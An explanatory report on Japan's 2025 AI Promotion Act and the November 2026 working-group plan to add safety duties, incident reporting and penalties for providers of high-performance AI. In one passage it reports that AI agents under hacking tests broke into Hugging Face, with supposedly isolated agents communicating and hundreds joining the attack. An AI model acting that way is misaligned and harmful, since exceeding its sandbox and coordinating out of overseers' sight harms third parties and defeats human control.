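# Japan's plan to add penalties to its AI Promotion Act (November 2026)

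## What does Japan's AI Promotion Act do, and why did it begin without penalties?

On 27 November 2026, a working group under the Japanese government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the AI Promotion Act. Providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and those that defied the government would be punished. The bill is aimed mainly at foreign companies, especially the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

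The bill would amend the AI Promotion Act, Act No. 53 of 2025. Its official English version is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). As the full title suggests, the law mainly promotes AI, but it also has some provisions on safety. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025. The government promulgated it on 4 June, when part of it took effect, and the rest followed on 1 September. It has 28 articles and no penalties. The law firm One Asia Lawyers, in *日本の AI 法制* (2026) ("Japan's AI legislation"), found that only Article 7 in substance places a duty on companies.

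Two advisory bodies did the preparatory work for the Act. The strategy panel (AI戦略会議), a group of academics, lawyers and company heads led by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, was launched on 11 May 2023, according to Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* ("Reading the new AI law", 2025). In the summer of 2024 the government set up a study group on the AI legal system (AI制度研究会) under the panel to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. Fukuoka, a lawyer, was a member of the study group. Its deputy chair headed the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), the public body that evaluates the safety of AI models.

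### What the Act contains

The largest thing the Act created is the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister leads it, and all other cabinet ministers are members. It began work in September 2025, according to Tsuda and Fujii's *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流* (2026) ("Global trends in AI regulation"). Its main product is the AI Basic Plan, which sets the direction for every ministry's AI programmes. The headquarters drafts the plan and the cabinet adopts it. The theme of the first plan, dated 23 December 2025, was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

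The Cabinet Office's *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025) explains the purpose of each clause to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills for legal soundness. It dates from January 2025 and covers a draft, so the wording may differ in places from the Act that the Diet passed. Under that draft, the headquarters could call on ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents and explanations. It could only ask for help from anyone else, and the officials had interviews with outside experts in mind.

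Article 7 says businesses are to use AI actively, to make their work more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with the policies of the state and of local governments. The draft defined businesses as anyone who develops or offers a product or service that uses AI, and anyone else who intends to use AI in business, so it covered both a developer of large models and a haulage firm with a chatbot. The drafters chose "must" deliberately. Universities and ordinary citizens need only endeavour to cooperate, and the Cabinet Office justified the stronger duty on businesses by their role in bringing research into society. But the drafters attached no consequence to a refusal, and the article doesn't list what cooperation involves.

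Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to a supervisory power. It tasks the state with gathering information on AI research and use at home and abroad, and with analysing cases in which someone harmed people's rights by developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or by unsuitable methods. Based on this work, the state gives guidance, advice and information to research bodies, businesses and others. The officials who drafted the article expected it to be used modestly, for questionnaires on how firms and public bodies use AI, an inquiry after a crime or a leak of personal data, warnings to the public, and reviews of whether existing rules needed changing. The draft article neither required companies to hand anything over nor allowed officials to enter premises or demand files. If a company is unwilling to answer, the government has to rely on the company's general duty to cooperate under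 Article 7.

Under Article 13, the state is also to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, chiefly those of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The Cabinet Office noted that these norms do not require governments to compel anyone, so it saw no problem with following them through non-binding guidelines. The headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025.

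The drafters expected to revisit the law. A supplementary clause requires the government to review it in light of international developments and social and economic change, and to act on the results. The Cabinet Office had in mind risks that were not yet visible in January 2025. If such risks appeared after the law took effect, or seemed likely to, the government would consider new measures, including legislation. The officials cited the review clause in the Food Safety Basic Act of 2003, which sets no deadline, as a precedent.

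### Guidance that does not bind

Hard law consists of binding rules that an authority can enforce, such as the European Union's AI Act, which carries heavy fines. Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and codes that companies follow by choice. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries published in April 2024, are soft law. They set goals such as safety, fairness and transparency, and let each company decide how to reach them.

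Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act is binding in form, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. In *中間とりまとめ* (2025), their interim report of 4 February 2025, the strategy panel and study group reasoned that such a law was still worth having because merely writing a duty into a statute exerts some discipline on companies, including foreign ones.

Japanese administrative practice gave them grounds for thinking so. The "guidance and advice" of Article 16 resemble what Japanese law calls administrative guidance (行政指導), a long-standing practice in which an agency asks a particular company to do something, or to stop doing it, without issuing a legal order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, compliance has to be voluntary, and officials may not treat a company worse because it declined. Companies often comply anyway. A bank or a drug maker deals with the same ministry year after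 year over licences, inspections and approvals, and has little to gain from a quarrel. It may also lose customers after a public rebuke. The strategy panel and study group's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), the results of the consultation on the draft interim report, includes a comment from a member of the public that even a voluntary request for information can carry de facto force when it comes from the government.

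The commenter saw this as a reason to restrain officials, while the drafters saw it as a reason to think penalties were unnecessary. It holds best for a company with a licence to renew or an office in Tokyo to protect, and less well for a developer abroad that sells its service over the internet. Companies' later refusals to cooperate with inquiries drew attention to this weakness.

### The case for leaving penalties out

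Officials had considered stronger measures a year before the Act. In May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team set out the options in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) ("On the approach to an AI legal system"). The team explained that Japan had relied on soft law because an ageing country short of workers needed AI, because legislation lags behind the technology, and because detailed rules of conduct could stifle innovation. Japan therefore had no binding rules for large or high-risk AI like those that Europe and the United States were introducing. The European Union was about to impose duties on the providers of the largest general-purpose models, and a US presidential order of October 2023 required developers of such models to report to the government.

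The team was open to following them in part. For developers of large general-purpose models, it suggested considering whether a statute should supplement the guidelines, because these models raise security risks that businesses further down the chain cannot easily deal with. The statute would set the basic duties, and a specialist body such as Japan AISI would work out the details with industry, an arrangement known as co-regulation. The team noted calls for improvement orders, and for publishing the names of the companies concerned, where people were likely to abuse an AI system. It also recorded concerns that rules cost money to follow, may frighten companies off, and are hard to enforce against developers in cyberspace, whether in Japan or abroad. The paper had already discussed, in outline, much of what the working group proposed in November 2026.

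The study group concluded that the state should respect companies' own initiative and legislate only where it could not expect voluntary effort to be enough. It met seven times between August 2024 and February 2025 and heard from fifteen researchers, companies and other bodies. In its interim report, the group reasoned that a law with penalties is easier to make effective because a public body can use compulsion. But such a law may hold back the field it regulates. Rules that restrict people's rights also have to be clear, so settling their scope takes time and leaves them inflexible afterwards. Soft law can change quickly and does less harm to innovation, but it depends on companies' goodwill.

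The decision to leave out penalties rested largely on a belief that existing law already covered many of the harms AI might do. The group's members drew up a table of these harms and the statutes that dealt with each. The Penal Code covers making computer viruses, and the police had already handled a case in which someone wrote one with generative AI. Defamation and copyright law had been used against a person who put celebrities' faces on pornographic videos. Vehicle safety law applies to a self-driving car that malfunctions, and employment law applies to a biased hiring system. For medical devices, transport and other essential services, the group wanted each ministry to keep using its own legislation.

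The table listed no existing law for the risk that humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most tasks as well as a person. The draft also listed none for harmful relationships between people and AI, such as when someone becomes absorbed in conversations with a chatbot and commits suicide. A member of the public suggested the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, and the group added it, although that statute is a framework for public policy and contains no rules for chatbots. The group left further study of the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks to the relevant ministries. The table is good evidence that Japanese courts can punish many people who misuse AI, but weaker evidence that the law already covered the makers of general-purpose models, since none of the listed statutes requires them to test a model before release.

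Japan's slow adoption of AI was another major consideration. The study group cited communications ministry figures showing that 9.1 per cent of individuals in Japan were using generative AI, compared with 56.3 per cent in China, 46.3 per cent in the United States and 34.6 per cent in Germany. Among companies, the share was 46.8 per cent in Japan and roughly 85 per cent in both China and the United States. The group feared that strict rules would slow adoption further, because Japanese companies take the law so seriously that they might hold back research and services more than a new regulation required. The Cabinet Office used the same lag as its main argument for having a law at all, and warned the Legislation Bureau that Japan could lose its international competitiveness.

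Because of that starting point, the Cabinet Office modelled the bill on the Health and Medical Strategy Promotion Act of 2014, and compared it with the basic laws on space and on cybersecurity. Laws of this type state principles, assign responsibilities, require a national plan and set up a headquarters to carry it out. Requirements for companies mostly belong in the laws for particular industries, so once officials had decided to write a promotion law, penalties would have been out of place in it.

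The figures on adoption can also support the opposite conclusion. In an international survey that the study group cited, only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, and 77 per cent wanted regulation. In a Cabinet Office poll, about 80 per cent of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had not used it felt more worry. If worry keeps people away from AI, rules that reassure them might increase its use, as the AI Strategy Team acknowledged in 2024. Penalties that applied only to a handful of model developers would also have little effect on a firm that wanted to try a chatbot.

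The argument that rules quickly become outdated counts much more against a statute full of technical requirements than against a short duty to answer the government's questions. The co-regulation that officials outlined in 2024 was meant to avoid this problem by keeping the details out of the statute.

### What critics said at the time

The study group published its draft on 26 December 2024 and took comments for four weeks. It received 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and associations. The passage on hard and soft law drew 975 comments from individuals, more than any other. Many of these commenters wanted a law with penalties. They wrote that guidelines had failed to stop sexual deepfakes, that developers were training models on artists' work without permission, and that companies' goodwill could not be relied on. The respondents were self-selected,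 so the numbers indicate how strongly they felt but don't measure public opinion in Japan. Their complaints were mostly about copyright and faked images, whereas the 2026 bill focuses on high-performance models.

Business groups and companies generally took the other side. The Japan Association of New Economy, which represents internet companies, feared that penalties would discourage research, and thought that duties without penalties could be effective enough. Microsoft praised the soft-law approach, and Google welcomed the reliance on existing laws. Yayoi, which makes accounting software, accepted that the government should be able to investigate, but wanted inquiries to be compulsory only in cases with serious effects on people's lives, safety or property.

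The most telling objection came from the electronics association JEITA, which pointed out that the draft relied on the law-abiding habits of Japanese companies, although foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan. JEITA added that many of those foreign companies had higher ethical standards than Japanese firms. SoftBank, the telecommunications group, warned that some foreign companies might weigh the risk of a penalty against the profit and venture into grey areas, and it asked for the same rules at home and abroad. The study group wrote in its interim report that the law should cover foreign companies and that the government might approach them through their Japanese branches, but it did not explain why a company that preferred to stay silent would answer.

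The consultation changed little. The secretariat replied to most comments that it would take note of them. In response to calls for penalties, it added to the report examples of crimes already punishable under existing law and a passage on what future guidelines might contain, such as steps by developers to reduce improper outputs. When the strategy panel and the study group met on 4 February 2025 to approve the text, officials told them that the substance had not changed. The members agreed without objection, and the meeting lasted half an hour. The minutes, *合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), record some members' reservations without naming the speakers. One member said that innovation and regulation need not conflict, and that where they do, the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can outweigh innovation in the short term. Another warned that one serious accident could suddenly make the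 public afraid to use AI at all.

President Trump revoked the American order, one of the foreign regulatory models of 2024, on 20 January 2025. The Japanese government sent its bill to the Diet on 28 February. The House of Councillors, the upper house, attached a non-binding resolution (*附帯決議*) asking the government to promote research on alignment, meaning work to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. It also asked the government to give due attention to the benefits of AI as well as to reducing its risks.

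On 14 July 2026, less than a year after the Act came fully into force, the cabinet adopted a second AI Basic Plan. One Asia Lawyers note that the plan provides for active and constant review of the legal system for AI, including the Act.

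## Why did the government decide that voluntary cooperation was not enough?

By the time the cabinet adopted that second plan, officials had been making inquiries under Article 16 for about a year. They began before the AI Strategic Headquarters existed, and the Cabinet Office reported the first results in September 2025 in *AI法に基づく調査研究等について* ("On research and inquiries under the AI Act"). The inquiries covered AI that makes sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people) and the use of AI in hiring and staff appraisal.

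### The first inquiries

Officials in the deepfake inquiry examined about 50 web applications that reportedly could make sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. Cloud companies hosting the others had suspended them for breaking the terms of service or told their operators to switch the function off. Downloadable programs were a harder problem. More than 10,000 programs for making images and video were publicly available, and officials confirmed that some could make sexual deepfakes. Even secondary school pupils could use them with the guides in circulation, and the programs keep working once downloaded. People mostly share the images in closed online groups, so officials thought they had probably not seen the full extent of the problem.

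For the hiring inquiry, officials interviewed several of the main developers and several employers. The developers described the steps they took to keep their systems fair and transparent, and the employers said that a person made the final decision. Officials found no major problem, but warned that some of the many new AI interview systems might have been built with less care. In a 2025 survey, only 22 per cent of job-seekers in their early twenties had been through an AI interview. The OECD put the use of AI in staff appraisal in 2024 at 11 per cent in Japan, compared with 90 per cent in the United States.

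Officials could try the deepfake applications themselves because the applications were open to anyone. For the hiring systems, they had to rely on what the developers chose to tell them, and a developer with something to hide had good reason to decline an interview. This problem is much greater with a large general-purpose model because the most important facts, such as the results of safety tests, are held inside the company.

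### Requests to OpenAI and X

The government also approached individual companies about particular products. In 2025 it asked OpenAI to improve its video generator, Sora, after people used it to make videos that closely resembled Japanese anime, according to a Kyodo report in Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

A more serious case followed in January 2026, when users of the social network X were altering photographs of real people into sexual images with its AI tool, Grok. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had called on X to address the problem and report how it planned to do so. Officials also sent written questions about how X protected people's privacy and their rights in their own likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread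 worldwide* (2026). Onoda said that X had not yet responded and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if things did not improve, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

Bernama reported that the next step might be guidance based on the AI law, which is also the last step the Act offers. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had already restricted access to Grok, but the Act doesn't give the Japanese government the power to do so. Onoda was describing the situation on the day she made the request public, so her remark doesn't show that X refused to answer. X said publicly that it removes "high-priority violative content", including non-consensual sexual images.

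Six months later, X faced a Japanese ministry with stronger powers. Under a separate law on large online platforms, the communications ministry (MIC) can demand information from companies, a power called report collection (報告徴収). It used this power on some of the platforms, reviewed their reports, and found that Google and X had not published all the information the law required. In July 2026 it issued formal recommendations telling both companies to correct and republish the material by 31 August. The dispute was unrelated to Grok's images, but MIC had the kind of power the Cabinet Office lacked in January, when it could ask X for a plan but could not demand one.

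### The companies that did not cooperate

In a draft outline circulated on 18 November 2026, the working group on the legal system wrote that the state had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that in some cases businesses had not cooperated. That sentence is the government's clearest statement that voluntary inquiries had failed. The news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) described the outline in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) ("Draft outline for AI law review limits penalties to defiance of reports and orders"). The working group did not name the businesses or the inquiries, and no public evidence connects the sentence with X or any other company.

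That makes the sentence hard to weigh, because it could describe a company that ignored a questionnaire about hiring software or one that withheld the results of a dangerous-capability test. The inquiries the government has made public were about deepfakes and hiring, which the working group now wants to leave to existing laws and guidelines. Its revision deals with AI that could cause serious disruption through cyberattacks, terrorism or unexpected behaviour. The sentence is therefore reasonable evidence that some companies will ignore voluntary requests, but not that the developers of the most capable models have done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all took part in the working group's hearing for AI companies on 11 November.

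According to the minutes of the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, one view was that voluntary information-gathering works in some areas but not in others, and that the time may have come to use hard law for certain disclosures. The minutes leave out speakers' names. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) ("AI law review: working group's draft considers safety duties and orders backed by penalties for high-performance AI") includes a summary of this meeting, but is mainly about the second, on 11 November.

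### What Article 16 does not reach

Members raised another problem that would remain even if every company answered every letter. One member pointed out that Article 16 presupposes that someone's rights have already been harmed, and that it is not meant as a sanction. It was therefore unclear whether the state could ask for a report when harm was only feared.

The article's wording partly supports this point. Officials can send a developer general questions about its latest model before anyone is harmed, but their power to analyse a particular case applies where harm to people's rights "has occurred". The article also lists "other necessary measures" alongside guidance and advice. This catch-all phrase is a weak basis for imposing a duty on a private company, because Japanese administrative law requires a clear basis in statute and the phrase comes at the end of a list of voluntary steps.

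Suppose a developer discovers during testing, before anyone has been harmed, that its unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Officials could ask about the model if they heard of it, but the developer would not have to tell them about it, then or later. If someone then used the model to cut off the electricity, the case would clearly fall under Article 16, but officials would be investigating damage they had no chance to prevent. Even then, the developer could refuse to answer their questions without penalty.

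Japan's other laws do not fill the gap. In 2025, the government had relied on laws for particular industries. A member of the working group observed that these laws regulate activity close to the point where people use AI, so no rules apply while a company is developing and experimenting with a model. For example, the financial regulator can ask a bank how it uses a chatbot but doesn't supervise the laboratory that built the underlying model.

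The Cabinet Office officials who serve as the group's secretariat accepted much of this argument. In their paper for the 11 November meeting, they proposed considering binding duties for companies that provide AI as a service, because existing laws did not cover them. For people and companies that use AI, they thought criminal law, industry laws and guidelines could handle most problems. 日本時事新聞 also reported a warning from the first meeting against using AI legislation to address every risk, since data protection and industry laws already deal with some of them.

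### A voluntary code on training data

The government was still producing voluntary rules in the summer of 2026. In late August, an expert panel largely approved a code on generative AI and intellectual property, and the government adopted it soon afterwards. *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a Kyodo report published in Japan Today, describes the draft code as based on the AI law.

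Under the code, AI companies should publish an overview of the programs they use to collect data from the internet, and avoid collecting from pirate sites. Rights holders can also ask whether a particular work is in the training data under certain conditions, such as when they are preparing to sue over an AI-generated image online that resembles the work. People who generate works with AI can ask too. The code also applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems and services in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026).

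Under the code's "comply or explain" approach, a company either follows a principle or explains why it does not. The code carries no penalties. The government plans to publish the names of companies that comply, with links to their disclosures, according to *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026). Companies do not have to reveal trade secrets or security-related information.

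Businesses had doubts about the code well before the government adopted it. In comments dated 26 January 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on. It also complained that the draft was unclear about what would count as an adequate explanation, and asked for examples of good practice. After the code was adopted, Amber V found that many Japanese internet users welcomed the effort but doubted that businesses, especially the big foreign AI companies, would follow rules that nobody could enforce.

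This doubt is reasonable. The draft cited stewardship codes, the voluntary codes for institutional investors, as a model. In corporate governance, shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can vote against its directors or sell their shares. A manga publisher can put comparable pressure on an AI developer only through the courts, and it may need the information about training data before it can decide whether to sue. A developer can also refuse to disclose trade secrets, which are likely to include much of what rights holders most want to know.

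However, the code cannot have influenced the working group much. The government planned to start collecting companies' responses around autumn 2026, so there was hardly any record of compliance to judge when the group first met in October. Copyright is also outside the planned revision. The government was content to leave training data to voluntary disclosure only weeks before it began drafting penalties for other matters, which suggests that the change of policy was narrow.

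### The events of 2026

By June 2026, the government had drafted a second AI Basic Plan that highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI. The government had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a Jiji Press report on the draft carried by Japan Herald. In response to the risk, the draft proposed closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers.

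In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The independent evaluator METR investigated the break-in and reported in August that agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. Japan's existing rules were not designed for this kind of incident. The 2025 study group had mostly listed laws that punish people who misuse AI, but no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack also happened during a developer's own testing, which Japan's industry laws do not cover.

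Reports of data breaches in Japan rose sharply in the autumn, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI-assisted hacking. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches caused by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate in October was roughly eight times the spring rate.

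The figure counts reports, and one attack on a shared contractor can lead many of its clients to report separately. It also doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI, which models they used, or whether the developers could have stopped them. Some may have used open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run without the developer's help. But the regulator could count the breaches only because Japanese data protection law requires companies to report them, while AI developers had no equivalent duty to tell the government when they learned that someone was using their models for an attack.

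### The reasons the government gave

The government's official reasons for the revision are broader than these events suggest. When it set up the working group, it cited growing concern that high-performance AI, through misuse or unexpected behaviour, could seriously endanger people's lives and health. In the draft outline of 18 November, the group wrote that worries about cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons and materials, and unexpected behaviour by AI had increased since the start of 2026. It also cited the failed inquiries and the duties that California and the European Union already impose on AI developers and providers. It concluded that the government must be able to collect information quickly from companies when serious harm has occurred or may occur.

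Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) described the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and the state's weak authority as the background to the bill. Kyodo, in a report of 11 November carried by the Chinese site ifeng, said the revision was meant to deal with major threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and to make sure that the government could act against malicious companies that refused to talk. A later Kyodo report, carried by Sina, also listed AI going out of control among the threats the revision was meant to counter. The working group's members may well have had the Hugging Face break-in and the October breach figures in mind too, since both fit the concerns the group described. But that is an inference from timing, as 日本時事新聞's account of the outline mentions neither.

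Opinion in and around the government had also begun to shift before July. In May, the digital policy group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) argued in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) ("AI White Paper 2.0") that it no longer made sense to discuss AI policy only as a choice between stricter and looser regulation. The group called the AI Promotion Act a starting point and wanted to combine rules with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and better public understanding of AI. It did not call for penalties, and it stressed that regulation alone could not make AI safe. In June, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council went further in a joint opinion on AI-era regulation. They wanted the government to create or strengthen rules where the risk justified it, and to enforce rules more firmly so that companies compete on equal terms. Akihisa Shiozaki, the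 state minister at the Cabinet Office, also said when he opened the working group's first meeting that a debate about simply tightening or loosening regulation was no longer adequate.

In its outline, the working group saw no need to change the 2025 Act's basic policy of promoting AI, and still considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such. It wanted binding rules only where existing law could not deal with unknown risks, or where harm on an unprecedented scale was becoming a concrete possibility. The foreign laws it cited had also weakened one of the main arguments against penalties, that they would hold back innovation. The largest American developers already had to satisfy regulators in California and Europe, so a similar duty in Japan would add less to their costs than it would have in 2025, if Japan required much the same information.

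## How was the revision drafted, and what must happen before it becomes law?

The working group produced its outline between 28 October and 27 November 2026, but the decision to reopen the Act was made several months earlier. On 10 July, at the meeting where the AI Strategic Headquarters settled the draft of the second AI Basic Plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised an "active" review of the rules on AI, including the AI Promotion Act. She wanted the government to be able to evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's record of the meeting, *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). She did not mention penalties, but her aim suggested a move towards compulsion, because the government can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees or the law requires it to.

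### The call for a review

On 1 October Takaichi gave her ministers instructions on AI at the Japan Growth Strategy Council. A new body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, met on 22 October to follow up. Its chair, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, told Digital Minister Toshiharu Furukawa to press ahead with reviewing the Act and related laws, and to strengthen Japan AISI. Furukawa had taken over AI strategy from Kimi Onoda. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) dates the start of the review to Kihara's request, but this overlooks Takaichi's promise in July.

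The half-hour meeting on 22 October gave little sign of how fast the work would go. The Prime Minister's Office's *AI・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026) lists three priorities that Kihara set for the end of the year, all concerning the wider use of AI: a picture of Japan in 2030, principles for structural reform, and a plan for putting AI to work. He left "strengthening AI governance" until after the New Year. 日本時事新聞 reported that the review of the Act was one of five draft topics before the council. Others included how to treat contracts made by AI agents and what AI means for work that the law reserves for licensed professions.

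The next step came on 26 October, when officials explained to the strategy panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会) how new working groups would proceed, including the one on the legal system. The panel is a newer body than the one that prepared the Act, although Yutaka Matsuo was also its chair in November 2025, according to the minutes of its second meeting. Most of the October meeting, the panel's seventh, was again about spreading AI. Officials presented figures showing that only 8.9 per cent of the health and welfare sector and 12.4 per cent of logistics and transport used generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

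### The seven members

George Shishido (宍戸常寿), a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the working group. The other members are Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University; Naoaki Okazaki, a computer scientist at the Institute of Science Tokyo; the practising lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura; Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA; and Miho Naganuma, who represents the business federation Keidanren. Cabinet Office officials write the papers.

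Four of the seven, Ikegai, Tonomura, Naganuma and Atsushi Okada, had helped to prepare the original Act. All four appear in the minutes of the joint meeting of 4 February 2025, at which the strategy panel and study group approved a report that recommended no new penalties. The choice of experts therefore doesn't fully explain why the government got a different answer this time. The minutes of both years leave out speakers' names, so it is impossible to tell how far any of the four changed their minds, and some may have favoured penalties from the start.

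The earlier study group had also included a member from an association of consumer advisers and the head of Japan AISI. The new group has neither, although it recommended a larger role for Japan AISI.

### Four meetings

State minister Akihisa Shiozaki, Furukawa's junior at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting on 28 October by saying that the government would review the whole legal framework for AI. Members then raised a wider range of options than any later draft contained. One suggestion was to consider emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. A direct penalty punishes the unsafe act or omission itself, without the authorities having to issue an order first. Members also warned that companies might hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them, and that most of the burden would fall on domestic companies if Japan could not enforce the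 law abroad. Someone also asked what to do about open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

On the evening of 9 November, Takaichi told an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would move ahead with reviewing the AI Act and related systems. At a press conference the next day, Furukawa described her remarks and added that the working group had already started. He also said that Japan would draw on Japan AISI's expertise to work with other countries on risk assessment, and hoped to host an AI summit soon. Takaichi's statement makes it more awkward for the government to let the review lapse, but it committed Japan only to a review, not to penalties.

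Officials presented the first draft text on 11 November, in a paper called 前回の議論のまとめ ("Summary of the previous discussion"). They saw a strong need for legally binding rules only where an AI system above a certain level of performance posed one of certain specified risks, and they listed four items for the law. The members heard from six AI companies at the same meeting. The group met in private, according to the Kyodo report carried by ifeng, and the government planned to publish an overall plan for the reform by the end of the year.

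A week later, on 18 November, the group held its third meeting by circulation, with officials sending the members the draft outline, とりまとめ骨子（案）, instead of convening them. The outline contained the most important choice of the whole process, which was to penalize companies for defying the authorities and not for unsafe conduct as such. This ruled out the direct penalties that had come up three weeks before. The draft gives the general reason that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate. It is hard to tell from the public record how much the members argued about this, because the minutes of the 11 November meeting were still in preparation the next day, and the Cabinet Office published only the draft outline for the third meeting.

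The group met again on Friday 27 November, with Shiozaki present, and set out the outline of the bill.

### How the text changed

The table compares the three versions. 日本時事新聞 described the first two, based on the Cabinet Office's papers. The last column combines the accounts of Jiji Press and Kyodo, as carried by Sina, with one detail from Faisal.

| | 11 November | 18 November | 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
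| Safety | Duty to take measures against specified risks | Duty to take measures against risks from AI | Same duty, with examples such as refusing to explain how to make biological weapons |
| Reports | Companies report to the state | Duty to report serious harm, plus report collection by the state | Duty to report serious incidents |
| State powers | Recommendation; order | Recommendation and order | Recommendation first, then order |
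| Penalties | For breaking an order | For breaking an order or the duty to report | For disobeying an order |
| Japan AISI | Not among the four items | Larger role | Technical assessments (Faisal) |

The second draft changed more than the rise from four items to five suggests. Officials merged the recommendation and the order into one item and gave penalties their own item, but the substantive changes were to the reporting rules and the role of Japan AISI. Under the first draft, a company could have ignored a request for information until the government issued an order. Under the second, failing to report could lead directly to a penalty, which addressed the complaint that companies had not cooperated with inquiries.

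The second draft was less clear about whether a company could be penalized for ignoring a recommendation. In the list of items, the penalties applied to companies that violated the duty to report or an order. In another passage, they applied to companies that did not follow a request for a report or a *recommendation*, as 日本時事新聞 noted. The sequence seems to have been settled by 27 November, when Kyodo reported that the government would first recommend, then order, and punish only a company that still refused.

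Some of the differences between the last two columns probably come from the reporting. Jiji described the safety duty only as preventing cyberattacks, but Kyodo also mentioned biological weapons and AI that breaks into other companies' servers, so the group is unlikely to have narrowed the duty to cyberattacks. Jiji mentioned punishment only for disobeying orders, while Faisal wrote that companies would also be penalized for false reports. Neither agency mentioned the on-site inspections or the maximum penalties Faisal gives, which are a fine of 100 million yen and a year in prison.

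The draft of 18 November did not specify the level of fines, a performance threshold or a date for submitting the bill to the Diet. As of 27 November, according to Kyodo, the detailed criteria for which companies the law covers were still to come.

### From outline to bill

Cabinet Office officials now have to turn the outline into legal text. In Japan, an amending bill lists precise changes to an existing statute, and this one would have to add penalties to a law that officials modelled on a promotion act. They may also need to rewrite the purpose clause, since the Act exists to promote AI and its basic policy is not supposed to change. By custom, ministries also clear any new penalty with the Ministry of Justice, and the ruling party's committees approve a bill before it goes to the cabinet. That would give the Liberal Democratic Party's digital policy group, which did not ask for penalties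 in its May white paper, a chance to seek changes.

The Cabinet Legislation Bureau examines the text clause by clause. A Cabinet Office paper of 20 January 2025, *ご指摘事項とその対応について* ("Points raised and responses to them"), records comments the Bureau made on the original bill. The Bureau asked why the draft referred in some places to measures "for" promoting AI and in others to measures "concerning" its promotion. It also pointed out that one clause, read literally, asked the public to take an interest in the promotion of AI research, when officials presumably meant AI technology itself. Officials clarified the usage and revised the text.

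Unlike that bill, the new one includes penalties, so an unclear phrase could decide whether a company has committed an offence. The Bureau therefore has more reason to press for exact definitions of terms such as "high-performance" and "serious incident". The working group has left many of these definitions for later.

Once the Bureau is satisfied, the cabinet approves the bill and submits it to the Diet. Jiji reported only that the government wants to finalise the bill early. Faisal says the target is the ordinary session of 2027, which is plausible because that session opens in January and normally lasts 150 days. A committee in each house examines the bill before the full house votes. If the House of Councillors rejects it, the House of Representatives can still pass it with a two-thirds majority. If the session ends first, the bill lapses unless the house handling it votes to carry it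 over. Either house can also attach a non-binding resolution on how the government should apply the law. Both did so in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act.

Even after the Diet passes the revision, companies might not know whether the law applies to them. Japanese statutes commonly leave thresholds and procedures to cabinet orders and ministerial ordinances, and the government could use these to set the level of performance or number of users in Japan at which the law applies. The criteria would then be easier to update as models improve, but unless the government published a draft of them first, the Diet would vote on penalties without knowing exactly who could face them.

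### How soon the changes could bind

The original Act moved quickly through its last stages. The government sent the bill to the Diet 24 days after the study group approved its report in February 2025. It could do this because officials had started drafting before the consultation ended. They were answering the Bureau's queries on 20 January, three days before the public comment period closed. The Diet passed the bill three months after receiving it, and the Act was fully in force about three months later.

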